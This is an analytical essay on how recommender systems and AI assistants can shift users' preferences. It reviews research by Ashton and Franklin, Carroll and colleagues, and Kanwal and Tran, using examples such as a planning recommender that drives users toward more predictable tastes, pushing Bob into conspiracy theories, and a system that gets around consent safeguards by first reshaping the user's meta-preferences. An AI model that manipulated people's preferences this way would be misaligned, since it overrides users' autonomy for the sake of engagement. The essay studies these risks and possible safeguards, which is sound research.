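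A request like the one about celebrity videos still needs checking over time. If the user later searches for celebrities by name, she may be giving in to a desire she rejects, or she may have changed her mind. The system could ask her after a few weeks whether she wants to keep the request. It should probably not drop the request just because she keeps clicking, since she predicted that she would.

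Not using a control is much weaker evidence than using one. Most large platforms offer reminders to take a break, but Saig and Rosenfeld point out that users have to set them up themselves. Someone without a reminder may be happy with how long she scrolls, or she may never have opened the settings. Saig and Rosenfeld propose that the platform learn when to suggest breaks, but their aim is to increase long-term engagement by letting a user's interest recover. A platform could therefore adopt their method without learning whether the user wants to spend less time there.

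Trials of new feeds are also getting longer. Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a "diversified" feed. The diversified feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very often, and more to posts likely to start a constructive discussion. Participants answered weekly surveys, and the researchers analysed roughly 20 million posts. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

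Two months of surveys are better evidence about living with a feed than a single rating of twenty tweets. But the researchers decided what the diversified feed should promote, so the result does not show that users would have asked for that feed. To find out, a platform could let a random group of users describe the feed they want, much as Allcott and colleagues let a random group set phone limits. Some weeks later, it could compare their satisfaction with that of users without this control, and check how many still wanted the feed they had described.

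## Systems that change the preferences they learn

If most users still want the feed they described two months earlier, they may have described it well, or two months of reading it may have changed what they like. A system that influences a person can also change which desires she endorses, so her later approval may be partly a product of the system. If the system shifts a desire and her meta-preference about it together, she will endorse the result whatever it is.

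Later endorsement is still some evidence that a change was good. A woman who learned to read at six is glad of it at thirty, and her schooling produced both the skill and the gladness. But successful indoctrination also leaves people glad, so we can't conclude from her gladness alone that the change was good.

### Wanting to like mushrooms

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a system can tell whether a change in a user's tastes is welcome only by knowing the user's meta-preferences. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because the dislike rules out many dishes. A recipe service that gradually changed this taste would be helping, but it would be meddling if it did the same to someone who was content to dislike mushrooms.

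They apply this argument to three remedies for manipulation. Everitt and colleagues (2021) would have a recommender choose content to suit the preferences the user would have had if she had never used it, so that it gains no reward from changing her actual tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalise shifts that differ from "natural" ones, defined as those a user would undergo with random recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) identify the causal paths that run through a user's preferences and stop the system from using them to raise its score.

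Ashton and Franklin object that none of the three remedies takes into account whether the user wants the shift. In the mushroom case, the first would recommend recipes as if the user still disliked mushrooms. The second would probably penalise the new taste, since random recipes are unlikely to produce it. The third would prevent the service from planning to introduce mushrooms gradually, because that plan works by changing what the user likes. Ashton and Franklin find the second remedy promising in principle, but think that random recommendations are a poor standard for what is natural.

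Their objection is sound, though it doesn't show that the remedies are useless. A designer who knows nothing about users' meta-preferences may reasonably prefer a system with no incentive to change anyone, even if it doesn't help those who hoped to change.

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender predict how an item will affect a user's preferences and ask for her consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. It could also show her the preferences it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her disown them. They concede that a recommender could get around these safeguards by first changing her meta-preferences so that she would consent. They consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences, but say nobody knows how easily a recommender could shift them.

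### Forecasting where a recommender will take people

Asking users for consent requires a forecast of how the system will change their preferences, and the 2022 simulations by Carroll and colleagues show how a platform might make one. In the simulations, a user picks an item from a list, and her preferences then shift slightly. The platform records only the lists and the picks. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on these records to estimate her preferences at each step, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to picks. To test a new recommender, they let it propose a list, have the network simulate a pick, add that pick to her history, and repeat. This lets a designer estimate a recommender's effects on preferences before releasing it.

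The method was tested on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. Their preferences start near 130° and shift towards what the users expect to be shown. Users' choices are most predictable when their preferences are near 270°, which gives the system an incentive to shift their preferences there.

Carroll and colleagues name two "safe" courses that preferences could take and treat large departures from them as suspect, without trying to define a bad shift. In one, the user keeps her initial preferences. In the other, she develops the preferences she would have had with random recommendations. They test for a departure by estimating how much she would have valued her actual picks under those safe preferences. Suppose a recommender moves someone's preferences from 130° to 270°, and she picks an item that matches her new taste exactly. If a perfect match is worth 1, the pick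 is worth cos 140° = −0.77 under her initial preferences.

They compared recommenders that maximise the next pick's value with recommenders that plan ahead, and trained each kind with and without a penalty for unsafe shifts:

| Value of users' picks, judged by | Next pick only | Plans ahead | Next pick only, penalised | Plans ahead, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
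| Their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead achieved the most engagement by driving users into one region of the circle. What they chose there had slightly negative value according to their initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting drop in engagement as slight, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which would be a substantial loss for a commercial platform.

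The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the same sum used to score them, so their higher sums are not independent evidence that the penalty helps users. Carroll and colleagues ran a more useful test by training recommenders only on the network's simulated users, as a real platform would have to do. When scored with the users' true preferences, the penalised recommender reached 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The network ranked the two correctly but estimated the unpenalised sum at 7.17, so a designer who relied on that estimate would have underestimated the harm.

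The simulated users had no meta-preferences, so the simulations cannot show which shifts they would have welcomed. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that their method will therefore penalise some harmless ones. The method could also treat harmful shifts as safe. For example, a person trying to keep up an interest in poetry might lose it on a random feed, and the method would classify that loss as natural.

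### Judging by earlier, current or later preferences

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked what a system should do, assuming its designer already knows every preference a person could come to have and how the system would affect those preferences. In their model, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how he evaluates events, including his beliefs and moods.

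Their main example is a user called Bob, to whom an AI system can show conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. In that state he values being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracies at −100. As a conspiracy theorist he values being left alone at −100 and being shown conspiracies at 100. If Bob starts in his natural state, the totals are:

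| Judged by | Two steps: leave alone | Two steps: show | Three steps: leave alone | Three steps: show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His initial preferences | 20 | −200 | 30 | −300 |
| His preferences at each step | 20 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| His final preferences | 20 | 200 | 30 | 300 |

The user's initial preferences always favour leaving him alone, and his final ones always favour showing him conspiracies. Judging each step by his preferences at the time favours leaving him alone over two steps but showing him conspiracies over three, because the later gains then outweigh the one bad step (−100). Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained for long-term engagement resemble this step-by-step standard. The usual way of training language models on human ratings is closer to judging by final preferences, since people rate an answer after it has affected them.

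In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, the three standards lead to different plans. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. His assistant should keep urging him to write if plans are judged by his initial preferences, and leave him alone if they are judged by his preferences at each step. If they are judged by his final preferences, the assistant should urge him until the last step and then stop, apparently because he would then recover his ambition and look back on the poetry with approval. The best plan under this last standard therefore includes choosing the state of mind from which he will judge it.

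Most readers will feel that Bob's natural preferences should count. But Carroll and colleagues give the same numbers to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes when tired but is glad of once energised. Many people would side with the energised Diana, although she has the same rewards as Bob the conspiracy theorist. A rule that uses only the rewards and their dynamics therefore cannot both protect Bob and nudge Diana. The two cases differ in what the change is and how it comes about, neither of which is represented in the numbers.

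Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either permits questionable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious allows a policy only if every preference state the person could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. This protects Bob but also prevents the system from getting Diana off the couch.

They acknowledge that their model has no explicit place for meta-preferences, and suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one reward function to another. Bob could then object to becoming a conspiracy theorist, and a tired Diana could welcome becoming energetic while still disliking the nudge, so the two cases would no longer be identical in the model. This would be an improvement, but once Bob had become a conspiracy theorist he might well approve of the change, and the designer would still have to choose between his judgement before it and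 his judgement after it.

### Making final endorsement a requirement

*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a workshop paper by Kanwal and Tran, asks the final one. The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, but only among policies that meet several constraints. One of them, reflective endorsement, caps D_refl, the paper's measure of dissatisfaction in hindsight, at a tolerance ε:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

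Bob's case shows how a system could satisfy this constraint by shaping the final preferences θ_T. If the system leaves him alone, he ends in his natural state, and if it shows him conspiracies throughout, he ends as a conspiracy theorist. He is equally glad of either result, so his final dissatisfaction is low and the constraint permits both policies. It excludes changes that leave a person unhappy with the result, such as urging the reluctant poet to write until the very end, but it permits a change of preferences thorough enough to leave the person satisfied.

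Kanwal and Tran have other constraints to prevent this. The most relevant is bounded influence, which compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Here d measures distance. The gap Δ(t) must never exceed a fixed limit, and its sum over time must stay within a budget B. A strict enough limit would stop the system from converting Bob.

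As written, the formula compares averages, so a policy that pushed a person strongly in one direction or the other with equal probability could show no gap. The limit on Δ(t) controls only the distance from the baseline, which a system could cover in one step, although Kanwal and Tran intend it to control the speed of change. The sum also counts a lasting change again at every step. A gap of 0.1 that lasts 50 weeks uses as much of the budget as a gap of 1 that lasts five weeks, so even a small change that the person welcomes will exhaust any fixed budget if it lasts long enough.

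A third constraint, inner coherence, limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. This could make matters worse for the unwilling delegator, whose habit conflicts with the kind of person she wants to be. An assistant could end the conflict by helping her to plan or by letting her stop caring, and coherence would improve equally either way. Epistemic integrity, which forbids the system to increase the factual errors behind her preferences, would stop an assistant from persuading her that she plans badly when she doesn't, but it would not stop her wish to plan from fading without any false belief.

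The last constraint, empowerment, may protect her best. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should preserve her ability to shape her own future, beliefs and preferences. An assistant could help her stay practised at planning without first deciding which of her desires is authentic.

Kanwal and Tran present all this as a sketch and report no experiments. They leave open how to measure dissatisfaction, coherence, distance and factual error, how strict each limit should be, and which baseline to use. The baseline could be minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. They accept that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable when someone's existing path involves addiction or other harm. They call their constraints "meta-preferences", but the system's designers choose them, and a user might have quite different views about how much she is willing to be changed.

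### A year of delegating

Suppose the unwilling delegator wishes in January that she wanted to plan her own evenings, but by December she no longer does. She may have found that she would rather spend the effort on other things, an adaptation she would approve of. Or the wish may have faded because she got out of practice, or because the assistant made delegating so much easier than planning.

Experiments on emotional support suggest that using an AI system can shift people's preferences towards it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had originally asked for a human. Yet only those who had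 chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI also shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal.

Random assignment makes it fairly clear that the short conversations caused the first shift, but it doesn't show whether people would endorse it. Some may have corrected a mistaken belief that an AI could not be supportive, while others may have moved away from human company in a way they would regret. A month of conversations is also much shorter than a year of delegating.

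By December, several of the delegator's records would look the same in either case. She would delegate every evening, no longer override the assistant's plans, and say she was content. Satisfaction ratings would be especially weak evidence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions, personalisation changed what people did but did not detectably change how they evaluated the AI. People whose AI used personal context did report feeling more influenced, so a direct question about influence may reveal something that a rating misses. But recognising the influence did not appear to help them resist it.

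A statement from January about which changes she would accept, and how they might come about, would be much more useful. Franklin and colleagues call views about how preferences change "preference-change preferences", and argue that an acceptable result does not justify every way of reaching it. She might write that she is happy to lose interest in planning if she finds something better to do, but not because she has forgotten how to plan. The assistant had little chance to influence this statement, though she could later have good reasons to reject it.

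A log of the assistant's behaviour would help to apply her conditions, because it could show whether the assistant discouraged her attempts to plan or made planning slow and awkward. She could also read the log in December and say whether she still approved of the change. If she withdrew her approval after learning how the change came about, that would be good evidence of erosion. Continued approval would be weaker evidence of adaptation, because the year may also have changed what she finds acceptable.

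A few weeks without the assistant would test whether her wish to plan returns with practice. If it does, disuse probably suppressed it. If she plans competently but still doesn't want to, she has not simply lost the ability, and adaptation becomes more plausible. Comparing many users randomly assigned more or less delegation would show how much of the fading the assistant causes on average, but not whether she would approve of it.

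Together, these records could settle the clearest cases. If the change met the conditions she set in January and she approved of it in December after reading the log, an assistant could reasonably treat it as adaptation. If it broke those conditions and she objected once she understood how it had happened, it was erosion. But if she would have rejected the change in January and sincerely approves of it in December, knowing all its causes, the records show only that she disagrees with her earlier self. An assistant should at least ask for the January statement before it starts planning her evenings, because by December she may not remember what she would have said.
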